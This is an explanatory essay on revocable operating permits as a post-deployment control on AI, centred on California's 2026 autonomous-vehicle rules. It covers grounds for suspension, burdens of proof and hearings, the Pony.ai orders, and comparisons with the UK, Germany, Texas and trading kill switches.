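# Revocable operating permits as a post-deployment control on AI

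## What a revocable operating permit is

A revocable operating permit is official permission that is legally required to run a system. A regulator can narrow, suspend or withdraw it after the system is in use. Airlines and banks have long worked under such permissions, and California applies the idea to self-driving cars. Its legislature allowed testing on public roads in 2012, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued its first rules for such tests in 2014 and for cars with nobody at the wheel in 2018. The company that holds the permit is responsible for how the system behaves. In California, that company is the manufacturer of the driving technology, regardless of who owns or rides in the car.

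Unlike most products, which are lawful until somebody finds a reason to stop them, a system that needs an operating permit is unlawful until the regulator approves it. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, nobody may run a vehicle in autonomous mode on the state's public roads except as state law and the DMV's rules allow. Under the companion rules for commercial use, the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a deployment permit has no expiry date and lasts until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the manufacturer gives it up. A regulator that withdraws such a permit doesn't need a new prohibition, because removing the exception makes the general ban apply again.

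### The permit beside four other controls

The permit overlaps with all the other ways governments deal with risky products. It differs from them in who has to act first, who has to make the case, and what happens to the product until a decision is made.

| Control | Who must act first | Who bears the burden of proof | While a dispute runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocable operating permit | The company, to start; the regulator, to narrow or stop | The company, on safety at the start; the regulator needs a recognised ground for a later order | No operation before the permit; after an immediate order, operation narrows or stops |
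| One-off approval before sale | The company | The company | The product stays off the market, but once approved it stays on |
| Registration | The company or owner | Nobody has to prove safety | Operation continues once the entry is in order |
| Recall | The manufacturer that finds a defect, or the agency that suspects one | The agency, if the manufacturer denies the defect | The product ordinarily stays in use |
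| Liability after harm | The injured person | Ordinarily the injured person | Operation continues |

One-off approval is most like the permit at the start, since both keep the product out of use until the company has satisfied a regulator. But a pure one-off approval only covers a design as assessed on a particular date, and a regulator that later changes its mind needs some other power to act. This suits software poorly. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) points out that frequent updates can make a driving system perform differently from earlier versions, so the safety record of last year's software is uncertain evidence about this year's.

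Registration is the least demanding form of control. In California, an autonomous car's registration card must identify the car as autonomous, and a manufacturer that wants a deployment permit must certify that it has registered with the federal road-safety agency. The authorities learn from these records what is on the road and whom to call, but not whether the cars drive safely.

A recall formally requires a manufacturer to fix a safety defect, whether or not the product needs a permit. If the manufacturer does not find the defect itself, the federal agency has to gather information and investigate, which generally takes between 4 and 18 months, according to the Congressional Research Service. During that time the agency ordinarily has no operating permission to suspend, so the cars can keep driving. In California, however, once a federal recall of an automated driving system is open, the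 DMV may immediately suspend the vehicles that the recall covers, without waiting for the repair.

Liability comes last, after someone has suffered harm, sued and, ordinarily, proved the claim. A claim for damages does not by itself take any car off the road. The prospect of damages may still make a company careful beforehand if it could pay them, so the DMV requires deployment applicants to show insurance, a surety bond or proof of self-insurance.

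A permit puts much of the burden of delay and uncertainty on the company. This makes permits attractive to a regulator facing a danger it does not yet understand, but it is also the main reason for caution. If a regulator stops a service that was safer than the human drivers it replaced, the public bears part of the harm until somebody corrects the error.

The type of order determines how much of that cost falls before a hearing. An immediate order takes effect before any hearing, and in California, requesting a hearing does not pause it. If the California DMV instead gives the usual 30 days' notice, a manufacturer that requests a hearing within ten days gets one before the order takes effect. Some regulators use a show-cause hearing, at which the permit holder must explain why an order should not stand.

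### Restriction, suspension, revocation and reinstatement

Suppose a company has a permit to run 200 driverless taxis in one city, at all hours, in all weather and at up to 45 miles per hour. The taxis then begin to stop abruptly in moving traffic when there is thick fog. The regulator orders the company to keep them off the road in fog but leaves the rest of the permit in force. An order that narrows a permit in this way is called a restriction. The regulator could also have cut the fleet, shortened the hours, closed certain roads to the taxis or required a human in each vehicle again.

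In January the same taxis start to misjudge pedestrians at crossings in clear weather. Limiting the weather or hours in which they operate would not solve this, so the regulator suspends the permit. All 200 taxis must stop until the company has resolved the problems the regulator identified. If the company fixes the fault, the regulator may reinstate the permit, which lets the service resume, perhaps with 50 taxis in daylight at first.

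If the company had instead known about the crossings in December and given the regulator false test results, the regulator could decide that it can no longer rely on the company at all and revoke the permit. Revocation ends the permission, so the company would normally have to win it again from the beginning.

California's rules differ somewhat from this description. The DMV must lift a suspension, a restriction or even a revocation once it is satisfied that the manufacturer has addressed the deficiencies, so a revocation in California can amount to a long suspension. Formal restrictions are also recent. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that under the earlier rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit when a company broke the rules.

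The DMV's powers depend largely on two legal standards. It may refuse a permit, or act against one after notice, on the basis of "unreasonable risk". Under the "imminent hazard" standard, which it adopted in April 2026, it may issue an immediate order because of how the vehicles perform. An imminent hazard is an operating condition that is substantially likely to cause or worsen a severe injury before anyone could finish investigating the risk.

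### The operational design domain and the safety case

A regulator can narrow a permit only if the permit has defined limits. For driverless cars, those limits come from the operational design domain, meaning the places, road types, speeds, weather and hours in which the manufacturer has designed the vehicle to drive and the regulator permits it to. The domains listed by the California DMV (2026) vary a good deal. Mercedes-Benz may deploy its system by day, at up to 40 miles per hour, on freeways and highways in and around four metropolitan areas and on certain interstate routes, but not in heavy fog or snowstorms. Nuro may deploy in two counties south of San Francisco at any hour, but only in fair weather and at 25 to 35 miles per hour.

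These limits cover what the vehicle is able to do as well as what it is permitted to do. A manufacturer must certify that its vehicles are designed so that they cannot drive themselves outside the domain, and it needs the DMV's approval before extending the domain, such as to a new area or type of road. A restriction on place or weather can therefore use a boundary that engineers have already had to build. How widely this kind of permit can be applied to other automated systems depends heavily on whether they have similar boundaries.

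A company applying for a permit writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe enough for a stated use. In California, the company must show that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and the case must cover cybersecurity, day-to-day operations and the safety of the AI itself, among other things. The DMV judges the case and may consult outside experts.

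A simple pass mark would be easier to administer than a safety case, but nobody has agreed on one. The Congressional Research Service found no standardised way to evaluate the more automated vehicles, and no consensus among developers and researchers on a preferred method. Until they agree, a safety case allows a regulator to assess a company's own reasoning, though it leaves a good deal to the regulator's judgement. In California, manufacturers must also complete set distances of testing, first with a safety driver and then without one, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

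### Who regulates driverless cars in the United States

Broadly, the federal government regulates the vehicle and the states regulate the driving. The Department of Transportation's National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for new vehicles, investigates defects and oversees recalls, but it does not license driverless operation. Owens explained in *NHTSA and the Future of Automotive Technology*, an essay from his time as the agency's deputy head, that the federal government, unlike many other governments, does not approve vehicles before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards. NHTSA can then act against any vehicle that presents an unreasonable risk to safety, even if no specific standard covers that risk.

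There are exceptions. Many federal standards assume a human driver with a steering wheel and pedals, so a manufacturer that omits them may need an exemption. Popa (2026), in *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*, reported one such exemption, which lets Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox charge for rides in a purpose-built car without a steering wheel, up to a cap of 2,500 cars a year. NHTSA has also issued temporary waivers for research and demonstration vehicles that do not meet the standards; 347 vehicles with automated technology received one between 2016 and 2024. When the agency learned of safety incidents under these waivers, Owens wrote, it suspended the vehicle concerned and similar ones until the operator understood the incident and had corrected or reduced any risks. NHTSA could act much like a permitting authority because these vehicles needed its permission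 to be on the road.

States license human drivers, register vehicles, and make and enforce traffic law. They may also require a permit for driverless operation, and their approaches differ considerably. Regulating the vehicle is hard to separate from regulating its driving when the vehicle drives itself. In NHTSA's 2017 guidance, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0 Best Practices for State Legislatures*, the Department of Transportation strongly encouraged states to leave the safety design and performance of automated driving systems to it alone. But California's permit depends on whether the cars pose an unreasonable risk on the road, which is difficult to judge without looking at performance. The state's DMV leaves the federal standards in place, requiring applicants to certify that their vehicles comply or show that NHTSA has exempted them.

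A robotaxi company in California needs two permits, one from the DMV for driving and one from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger carriers, for passenger service. A summary by San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA, notes that a company cannot get the CPUC permit without a DMV permit. The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* distinguishes pilot permits from deployment permits, each with or without a driver. The law blog Inside Global Tech reports that the DMV's April 2026 rules did not change the CPUC's requirements.

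A company may receive one of the two permissions before the other. In November 2025 the DMV expanded the area where the robotaxi company Waymo could drive. According to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, Waymo still needed the Commission's approval before it could carry passengers in San Diego.

The California State Assembly paper, which legislative staff prepared for a June 2026 hearing, reports that 36 companies hold permits to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58, and six hold permits to test without one. Permit holders logged more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, nearly half of them driverless. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, more than half with passengers aboard.

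The same paper is inconsistent about deployment permits, which allow commercial operation. It lists three companies that have received a driverless permit and one with a permit for a system that still needs a human, but later gives the number of current holders as "one or two", and then names Waymo as the only one. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025) lists three deployment permits in March 2025, for Mercedes-Benz, Nuro and Waymo, and the DMV's current list, as of 5 November 2026, adds a fourth, for Zoox. Mercedes-Benz is the company whose system needs a human. The Assembly paper's three driverless recipients probably include Cruise, a robotaxi company that had by then lost its permit. The paper's figure of 36 testers is also uncertain, since the DMV's lists contain 30 names in March 2025 and 26 in October 2026. Its figure of six driverless testers matches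 the DMV's current list.

### General-purpose models

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and companies build it into many products, such as chatbots and coding agents. Often the developer keeps the model on servers that it controls and sells access. It can then change the model's availability or behaviour after release, from blocking one user to shutting the model down entirely. Policy researchers call such a change a deployment correction. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can download these and run a copy, which the developer cannot shut down.

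Much of what makes the Californian permit workable is harder to find in general-purpose AI models. A robotaxi fleet has a territory, a top speed and one company responsible for it. A single general-purpose model may draft a letter for one customer while it edits software for another, in different countries and inside products that its developer has never seen. It is unclear what its operational design domain would be, or who would hold the permit for a copy on a stranger's computer. Suspending the permit might also interrupt thousands of businesses that had done nothing wrong. Still, California kept its permits revocable because a system can pass every test before release and prove dangerous only in use, and that concern applies to these models too. Can a regulator use revocable permits for general-purpose models, and if so, for which ones?

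## Setting the conditions and the grounds for suspension

A regulator's power over a permit depends mostly on the conditions the company accepts at the start and the grounds on which the regulator may later act against it. California rewrote both on 28 April 2026. The new deployment rules, in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, are detailed enough to serve as a drafting model, though they also contain mistakes that drafters can learn from.

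### What a company must show first

An applicant starts by declaring its operational design domain. It also lists the conditions in which its vehicles cannot drive reliably, such as fog, black ice or construction zones, and describes what a vehicle will do when it encounters one. It must send each local authority in the area a list of the public roads the vehicles will use, with the hours and the starting date. The company sets these limits itself, but it has some reason to keep them narrow, since it must then test throughout the domain it has declared.

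Companies must test in stages. For light vehicles, a company must complete 50,000 miles on public roads with a test driver before it may test without one, and another 50,000 driverless miles before it may offer a driverless service. For vehicles above 10,000 pounds, each stage takes 500,000 miles, of which the company may drive up to 400,000 outside California. Vehicles that stay below 25 miles per hour need only 10,000. The California State Assembly paper notes that the 2018 rules did not require companies to move through stages like these.

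Fifty thousand miles of testing is less than Waymo's fleet averaged every day in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. That much testing should reveal whether a car brakes for shadows, but probably not a fault that injures somebody once in ten million miles, so the safety case matters a lot.

The safety case must cover five areas. One, "functional safety", concerns what happens when a component fails. Another, "safety of the intended function", concerns a system that works exactly as its engineers meant and is still dangerous, for example because low sun blinds its cameras. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department asks only for a description of how the evidence supports the case, since the full evidence may be highly technical and voluminous. Unless it asks for more, the DMV judges the argument without most of the test results behind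 it, though the company signs under penalty of perjury.

Each vehicle must also carry a recorder that stores sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep that data for three years. No such recording is required for incidents without a collision, such as a near miss or a car blocking an ambulance.

### Reports instead of renewal

A testing permit lasts two years, after which the company must apply to renew it. A deployment permit under § 228.16 never comes up for renewal, so no full review is scheduled unless the company wants to change something. The California DMV relies instead on regular data and on its power to demand information about incidents.

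Until April 2026, only testing permits required companies to report to the California DMV, so a company that moved to commercial service could stop reporting. According to the *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025), a proposal from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, the autonomous mileage that companies reported in California fell from 9.1 million miles in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024, probably because Waymo was moving its operations from testing to deployment.

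Permit holders must now send the DMV the crash reports that federal rules require, and must keep doing so even if the federal government drops its requirement. They must also report miles driven, system failures and immobilisations every quarter. A company with nothing to report must say so, which is sensible because a statement, unlike silence, can later be shown to be false.

Much depends on how the rules define an incident. A vehicle is immobilised if it stops in a live traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, in person or remotely. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times and were once kept on hold for 53 minutes. The California State Assembly paper gives this as an example of immobilisation, but adds that the cars ultimately completed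 their trips. Any that did so without a human driving them would fall outside the definition, however long they had blocked the road. The reporting rules also leave a gap for hard braking, which can cause rear-end collisions. Companies must report it during testing and when they first apply, but not once they are in commercial service.

Some evidence comes from police rather than the company. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car apparently break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it for priority review. After a traffic stop, however, the officer leaves the notice in the car and doesn't have to send the DMV a copy, so the department may depend on the company to report it. The notice carries no set penalty, and the Assembly's staff found it unclear what the DMV would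 do with one.

### Which changes need fresh permission

Under § 228.12, a permit holder must apply again, and wait for approval, before it makes any of seven kinds of change:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a new geographic area
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation
- the removal of a restricted condition, such as fog
- an increase of more than 15 miles per hour in maximum speed

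The application needs an updated safety case and normally 25,000 more test miles, or 250,000 for heavy vehicles.

Most of these are fairly easy for outsiders to check, since anyone can see a robotaxi on a freeway, but they track danger less well. Under the rule's wording, a company could raise its top speed from 30 to 45 miles per hour without applying, even though that multiplies the energy of a crash by 2.25. Going from 50 to 66 would need approval, even though it multiplies the energy by only about 1.7. A percentage would have worked better than a fixed number of miles per hour.

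The larger omission is the driving software. Under § 228.12, a company could, without fresh approval, replace the part of its system that predicts what pedestrians will do, as long as the cars kept to the same roads, speeds and hours. If the change affects what the company said in its application, it must tell the DMV within ten business days, but the new software may already be in use by then. A decent argument for this is that updates often repair faults, and if each one had to wait months for approval, cars would go on driving with faults their makers knew how to fix. California requires companies to certify that they will provide necessary updates at least once a year.

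American medical-device law takes a middle course by letting manufacturers get some changes approved in advance. Retraining may improve software that looks for tumours on scans, but a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness ordinarily needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022, the law has let a manufacturer ask the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI devices recommends that the plan describe the intended modifications, set out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. Suppose the plan covers retraining on images from a new scanner and sets a minimum accuracy. The manufacturer can release a retrained version that reaches that accuracy without a new submission. The ordinary rules apply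 to a version that falls short and to any change the plan does not cover.

California's list covers the outer limits of the permit and is the same for every company. A permit could also include a change control plan, which covers what happens within those limits for a specific product. For example, a robotaxi company might agree in advance which tests every software release must pass, how many cars will receive it first and what result would make the company withdraw it. But a plan covers only the changes someone foresaw, and the regulator needs enough expertise to tell a demanding test from an easy one.

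### The grounds for an order

Section 228.24 contains ten grounds that require 30 days' written notice and nine that allow an immediate order. They sort into five kinds.

| Kind of ground | After 30 days' notice | Immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous performance | Unreasonable risk | Imminent hazard |
| Misleading the regulator | Incorrect or misleading information in any submission | Misrepresentation about the safety of the driving system |
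| Undisclosed functions | No separate ground | Deploying autonomous functions that the application did not disclose |
| Failure to report or comply | Unreported changes, unanswered information requests, lapsed insurance, any other breach of the deployment rules | None |
| Action under another law | Federal out-of-service order, suspended motor carrier permit, federal transit directive | The same three, plus an open recall, a federal finding that the system disables required safety equipment, or loss of the state manufacturer's licence |

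The ground of dangerous performance has the widest reach, because the DMV can act on behaviour that nobody thought to prohibit, without showing that the company broke a rule. But cars that jam an intersection will seldom be an imminent hazard, so the DMV will usually need to take the slower route. Neither standard sets a numerical threshold, so a company can't tell in advance how many bad stops the DMV will tolerate. That uncertainty may make some companies more careful, and it will lead others to dispute the DMV's decisions.

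The slower route also appears to contain a copying error. It applies where "the conduct of autonomous vehicle testing on public roads" poses an unreasonable risk, but these rules govern deployment, which they define as taking place outside a testing programme. The provision on immediate restrictions uses the same words. A company facing a 30-day notice could argue that this ground does not cover its commercial fleet, and the DMV would then need to find another breach. Anyone reusing the text should correct this first.

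It is often easier to establish that a company misled the regulator than that its cars are dangerous, because the DMV can compare the company's statements with the company's recordings. Misleading the regulator also matters because a regulator that relies on a company's data for nearly everything cannot sensibly supervise a company that falsifies it. This ground does not cover an honest company with a dangerous car, and it may encourage companies to disclose less and to communicate through lawyers. The notice version covers information that is merely "incorrect", so a mistake in a quarterly spreadsheet is technically enough for suspension, though a proportionate regulator would be unlikely to suspend a fleet for one.

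Suspension for undisclosed functions applies when a company quietly adds a new capability, but not when a disclosed function starts to behave differently after an update, which is probably the more common problem. Applicants also have an incentive to describe their functions so broadly that almost anything they later release will count as disclosed.

Grounds for suspension based on companies' own reports create the most awkward incentives. If a regulator suspends whichever company files the most reports, it punishes the company that looks hardest for its own faults. California's old "disengagement" reports counted every time a test driver or the system switched off autonomous mode, even as a precaution, so a company that wanted a low count had a reason to leave it on longer. The California DMV dropped these reports because they gave no meaningful insight into safety. Their replacement counts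 only takeovers that follow a malfunction or degradation of the system. This removes the penalty for caution, but the company now has to decide what counts as a malfunction.

The new grounds improve on this by making it a violation of the permit to withhold a report, without setting a number of reports that triggers an order. The DMV can also open an inquiry based on a credible report from another agency or a member of the public, or on something posted on a public platform, and failure to respond is a ground for suspension. A company that doesn't report an incident therefore risks the DMV learning of it from a bystander's video. Companies that report honestly are only partly protected, because the DMV may still use their reports as evidence of unreasonable risk, and § 228.24 gives them no credit for finding a fault on their own.

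Grounds that depend on another law save the DMV from repeating work. If federal investigators have already established a defect, the state can act on their finding. But the state then depends on the other agency's timing and accuracy. The recall ground may also make a manufacturer slower to declare a recall voluntarily, since doing so could give California a reason to stop its cars that same day.

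### Pony.ai's two orders

Pony.ai, a Toyota-backed startup, was the first company to have a driverless testing permit suspended in California. On 28 October 2021, one of its cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign while turning right in Fremont. Nobody was hurt. *California Halts Pony.Ai's Driverless Testing Permit After Accident* (Jin and Goh, 2021) quotes the state's Department of Motor Vehicles as saying that it suspended the permit on 19 November with immediate effect. Ten cars were registered under the permit. Pony.ai could still test with safety drivers.

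NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022) contains Pony.ai's account of the cause. Tiny rounding errors led a diagnostic check to register a mismatch in the car's location data and shut the driving system down. Pony.ai rewrote the code on the evening of the crash and had updated every affected vehicle by the next day. The DMV's "immediate" suspension came 22 days after the crash and three weeks after the repair. NHTSA told the company in February 2022 that it considered the fault a safety defect, and Pony.ai filed a recall covering three vehicles on 3 March.

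The second order concerned Pony.ai's safety drivers. On 24 May 2022, according to TechNode's *California revokes Pony.ai permit in blow to company's self-driving aspirations* (2022), the DMV revoked the company's permit to test with safety drivers. UPI (2022) reported that the department found numerous violations on the driving records of active safety drivers while reviewing Pony.ai's application to renew the permit, and that the company had failed to monitor those records.

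Later accounts confuse these events. The California State Assembly paper quotes a claim from *A Blueprint for Improving Automated Driving System Safety*, a University of California report, that the DMV swiftly revoked the permit after the crash. But the news article that the *Blueprint* cites for this claim is about the revocation in May 2022, and the DMV's own statement from 2021 shows that the crash led to a suspension. The Assembly paper also counts only two DMV actions against manufacturers, though Pony.ai alone received two orders before Cruise lost its permits. The Assembly paper dates the return of the safety-driver permit to the end of 2022. According to the *Blueprint*, Pony.ai still had no permit for driverless testing in California as of October 2023.

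If the 2026 grounds had applied, the DMV could not have used the recall ground until March 2022, four months after the fault was fixed. The imminent hazard ground is hard to apply to a repaired rounding error and a damaged sign, unless the DMV doubted the repair or suspected similar faults elsewhere in the code. Jin and Goh found it unclear which aspect of the crash prompted the suspension. Under the present rules, 30 days' notice or a temporary return to safety drivers would probably have fitted the facts better.

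The revocation is the more troubling precedent for a permit without an expiry date. The DMV found the drivers' records because a renewal required it to look. The quarterly reports on a commercial fleet would not show whether a company still checks the people it relies on. A full review every few years, even if the permit stayed in force meanwhile, would restore that scrutiny without bringing back the risk that a late form stops a service.

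### Texas, the United Kingdom and Germany

Texas requires much less at the start. Under Senate Bill 2807, which its legislature passed in 2025, a company needs authorisation from the Texas DMV to carry passengers or goods commercially in a vehicle with no human driver. The company mainly supplies written statements, including that its vehicles can obey traffic law, carry a recording device and can reach a safe state if the driving system fails. It doesn't have to complete a set test mileage or write a safety case like California's. The main safety ground for later action is that operation endangers the public. This approach is easy to understand and leaves companies free to develop their systems as they like, but the department has less to compare a company's performance with, so it will tend to learn about weaknesses when the vehicles are already in commercial use.

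The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes permission depend on a legal test of whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and lawfully. Ministers must set safety principles that aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. They may change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation if a vehicle no longer passes the test or the responsible company no longer meets its obligations. In its 2022 plans, which the *Blueprint* summarises, the government already expected companies to supply data for checking whether an authorisation remained valid and how often vehicles broke the rules. The comparison with human drivers gives officials a benchmark that California's "unreasonable risk" standard lacks, though they still have to work out how a careful and competent driver performs.

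The Act also makes it a crime to give false safety information or withhold it, with a more serious offence if someone dies or is seriously injured. This seems a better way to deal with dishonesty than relying on the permit alone. If the only strong response to a lie is to stop the cars, passengers suffer along with the company, and a regulator may hesitate to act if the cars themselves seem safe. A prosecution can punish the people responsible while the service continues under closer supervision.

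Under Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving, the Federal Motor Transport Authority grants an operating permit for the vehicle, and an authority under state law approves the area where it may drive. Either authority can withdraw its approval when the conditions for it are no longer met. A software flaw therefore affects the federal permit, while a badly chosen stretch of road affects only the local approval. The law also requires the manufacturer to report any tampering it detects with the vehicle's electronics, and requires a human technical supervisor who can deactivate the vehicle remotely. Each authority can assume that the other is watching, a risk that California avoids for driving because the DMV decides on both vehicle and territory.

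### Cut-offs that act without an official

Suspension on any of these grounds requires an official's decision, which took 22 days in Pony.ai's case. Financial regulators could not wait that long, because a faulty trading program can ruin a firm in minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) therefore adopted the market access rule in 2010, which requires brokers to have automatic controls that block orders before they reach an exchange if the orders exceed preset credit or capital limits, or if their price or size suggests an error. The European Union's 2017 standards for algorithmic trading go further by requiring a firm's system to disable itself after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. The standards also require firms to have a "kill functionality" that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

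How well a rule of this kind works depends on the controls firms actually build. On 1 August 2012, when the American rule was already in force, a software error at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of orders into the market in about 45 minutes while the firm was trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automatic emails pointing to the problem before trading opened. Nobody acted on them, and no control stopped the orders. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case brought under the rule.

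For driverless cars, the SFCTA framework comes closest to a trigger of this kind. It has five stages, from testing with a safety driver to full commercial service, each with limits on matters such as fleet size, area and hours. An operator moves up by meeting numerical standards for collisions, unplanned stops, obstruction of emergency crews and other measures. If it falls below them, the regulator can give it provisional status or move it back a stage. The thresholds are placeholders, and the authority had to demonstrate the scheme on synthetic data because California did not collect enough real data. The framework also leaves the regulator some discretion, so the thresholds work more as presumptions than as strict cut-offs. Still, a company would know in advance roughly how poor its performance would have to be for it to be moved back.

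Two differences between trading and driving limit how far a driving permit could rely on automatic suspension. A broker's system counts every order it sends, whereas many road incidents are counted only if a person notices and classifies them, and an automatic penalty makes it more tempting to classify them leniently. A trading program can also stop instantly without blocking anyone's way, while a moving car needs somewhere to go. In Pony.ai's Fremont crash, a diagnostic check automatically shut down the driving system, and less than two and a half seconds later the car's momentum carried it into the sign. An automatic trigger in a driving permit should therefore bar new trips but let cars already on the road finish theirs or pull over safely.

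## What must be proved, by whom and how quickly

Where no automatic cut-off applies, an official must decide whether the evidence is strong enough to act on. In California, the legal standard the DMV invokes determines how much the agency must prove and whether the driverless cars keep running while the company argues its case.

### Unreasonable risk, good cause and imminent hazard

Until April 2026, the California DMV's permits for commercial fleets depended mostly on whether the vehicles were safe. The department approved a fleet once it was satisfied that the vehicles were "safe to operate on public roads". It could suspend a permit at once if their performance showed that they were "not safe for the public's operation", wording it used against Cruise in 2023. The new rules use "unreasonable risk" as the test for approval and "imminent hazard" as the test for an immediate order.

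The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* explains both changes in much the same way, saying that the new terms are clearer and match federal standards. It doesn't mention that the threshold for an immediate order has risen. The old standard, "not safe", required no particular severity or urgency, so the DMV could have stopped a fleet at once over frequent minor crashes. An imminent hazard must threaten severe injury soon, so lesser dangers now ordinarily require 30 days' notice.

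Lawyers at Inside Global Tech point out that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk". Since the DMV took the term from NHTSA's standard for defects, federal case law is probably the best guide to its meaning. *United States v. General Motors* (1977) concerned carburettors that could cause engine fires. A federal appeals court held that such a dangerous defect posed an unreasonable risk even though it had injured few people, because the law was meant to prevent serious injuries before they happened.

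Suppose a driverless fleet has half as many serious crashes per mile as human drivers but often fails to recognise people in wheelchairs. The company could argue that a fleet that makes the streets safer overall can't pose an unreasonable risk. The DMV could reply that a known fault is unreasonable if the company could fix it at modest cost. The DMV's position seems stronger, because recall law doesn't excuse a defect just because the rest of the car is safe, and people in wheelchairs would still face the risk from this fault.

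To act on an unreasonable risk after notice, the DMV needs "good cause" to find that the risk exists. The rules don't define this term either. In an employment case, *Cotran v. Rollins Hudig Hall* (1998), the California Supreme Court took good cause to mean a fair and honest reason that is not trivial or arbitrary and is supported by an appropriate investigation. If a hearing officer read the DMV's rules the same way, the department would need a reasoned case, but it wouldn't have to show that another crash was about to happen.

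The rules also don't set a standard of proof for the hearing. In California, an agency ordinarily has to prove its case to take away a licence. The courts require clear and convincing evidence for a doctor's licence, partly because doctors must complete long training and pass examinations, but for most business licences the agency only has to show that its case is more likely true than not. The lower standard probably applies to a deployment permit, though a company that has driven 100,000 test miles and written a safety case might argue that its permit was as hard to earn as a professional licence.

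Because the burden of proof shifts once a company holds a permit, the same evidence can lead to different results. Suppose a fleet has had three crashes in the rain, and nobody can tell whether they were bad luck. That doubt may be enough for the DMV to refuse the company's application to expand into a rainier county, but probably not to suspend its existing service.

The definition of an imminent hazard used by the California DMV counts only injuries that are likely to happen before the investigation ends, so whether a danger qualifies depends partly on how long the investigation will take. If a software fault would cause a fleet to severely injure someone once every 180 days on average, at a steady rate, the chance of at least one severe injury is about 15% during a 30-day investigation and about 49% during a 120-day one. The DMV therefore has a much better argument for an immediate order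 if it needs four months to find the fault, even though the cars are equally dangerous in both cases. Doubling the fleet would also strengthen its argument, since the injuries would come twice as often. The rules also don't specify which injuries count as "severe".

This gives companies a reason to answer the California DMV's questions quickly. The DMV first proposed giving them 72 hours to answer a preliminary notice and ten days to answer a fuller request. It dropped both deadlines after manufacturers complained that they couldn't investigate an incident properly in that time. Companies must now make a good-faith effort to answer within a reasonable time, and the DMV can demand a faster answer to a preliminary notice if it believes there may be an imminent hazard.

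Crash reports may also arrive later than the DMV first planned. It proposed to require them within 24 hours of an injury or death so that it could act if necessary. The final rules instead follow the federal timetable, which since June 2025 has allowed five days for the most serious crashes.

Two members of the public asked the DMV to require any company with more than three accidents to attend a public hearing and face possible suspension. The DMV refused because it considered a fixed number too rigid and wanted to evaluate the safety of the system as a whole, so it still has to judge case by case how many incidents show that a fleet is unsafe.

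### Notice first, then the order

When the DMV gives 30 days' notice of an order, a company that requests a hearing within ten days gets one before the order takes effect. If the DMV hasn't reached a decision by the effective date, § 228.26 requires it to postpone the order until it does, and the cars stay on the road in the meantime. A company that misses the ten-day limit can apparently still request a hearing for up to 60 days, but it isn't entitled to one before its cars must stop.

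The hearing covers only the grounds listed in § 228.24. A company may dispute whether its cars pose an unreasonable risk, but it has no clear right to argue that a ban on night driving would have been enough. This is a weakness in rules that otherwise encourage the DMV to choose a restriction when a full suspension isn't necessary. A company should be able to challenge the severity of an order as well as the reason for it.

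### The order first, then a hearing

The company has five days after an immediate order to request a hearing. The DMV must hold it within a reasonable time, at most 21 days after the request. The order stays in force throughout this process.

Under the earlier rules, this was a show-cause hearing, so the burden fell on the company even though the California DMV had acted first. The DMV explained in its initial reasons that it had removed the show-cause paragraphs, and its final reasons do not mention restoring them. The paragraphs are easy to mistake for current law because the order that adopted the new rules prints old and new wording together.

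If those paragraphs are gone, the state's general rules for licence hearings apply, and the DMV probably has to prove its ground for the order. The company should still prepare as if it had to show cause, because the DMV does not have to lift the order until it is satisfied that the company has addressed the problem.

The rules also set no clear deadline for a decision after a suspension hearing. When the DMV refuses a permit, the hearing officer must notify the company of the decision within 30 days of the hearing. The section on suspensions refers to that procedure but does not repeat the time limit, so a company whose cars are already off the road can't be sure the limit applies.

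### Who hears the case

The DMV's director conducts the hearing or appoints a hearing officer from the department's staff. The same department therefore investigates the company, issues the order and judges whether the order was right. This is open to objection because an employee may be reluctant to find that the director stopped a fleet without sufficient reason, especially after a well-publicised crash.

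The Supreme Court considered a similar objection in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), in which a state medical board had investigated a doctor and was going to decide whether to suspend his licence. The Court held that having the same body investigate and decide a case does not by itself make a hearing unfair, and that the doctor needed stronger evidence of bias. Using the department's own staff is also practical, because they may already understand the permit and the DMV can make them available at short notice. A company that loses can ask a court to review the decision.

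In *California DUI Lawyers Association v. Department of Motor Vehicles* (2022), however, a California appeals court held that the DMV could not have the same employee present its case and decide it in a hearing on suspending a driver's licence. The DMV should therefore use different people for the two jobs in permit hearings as well.

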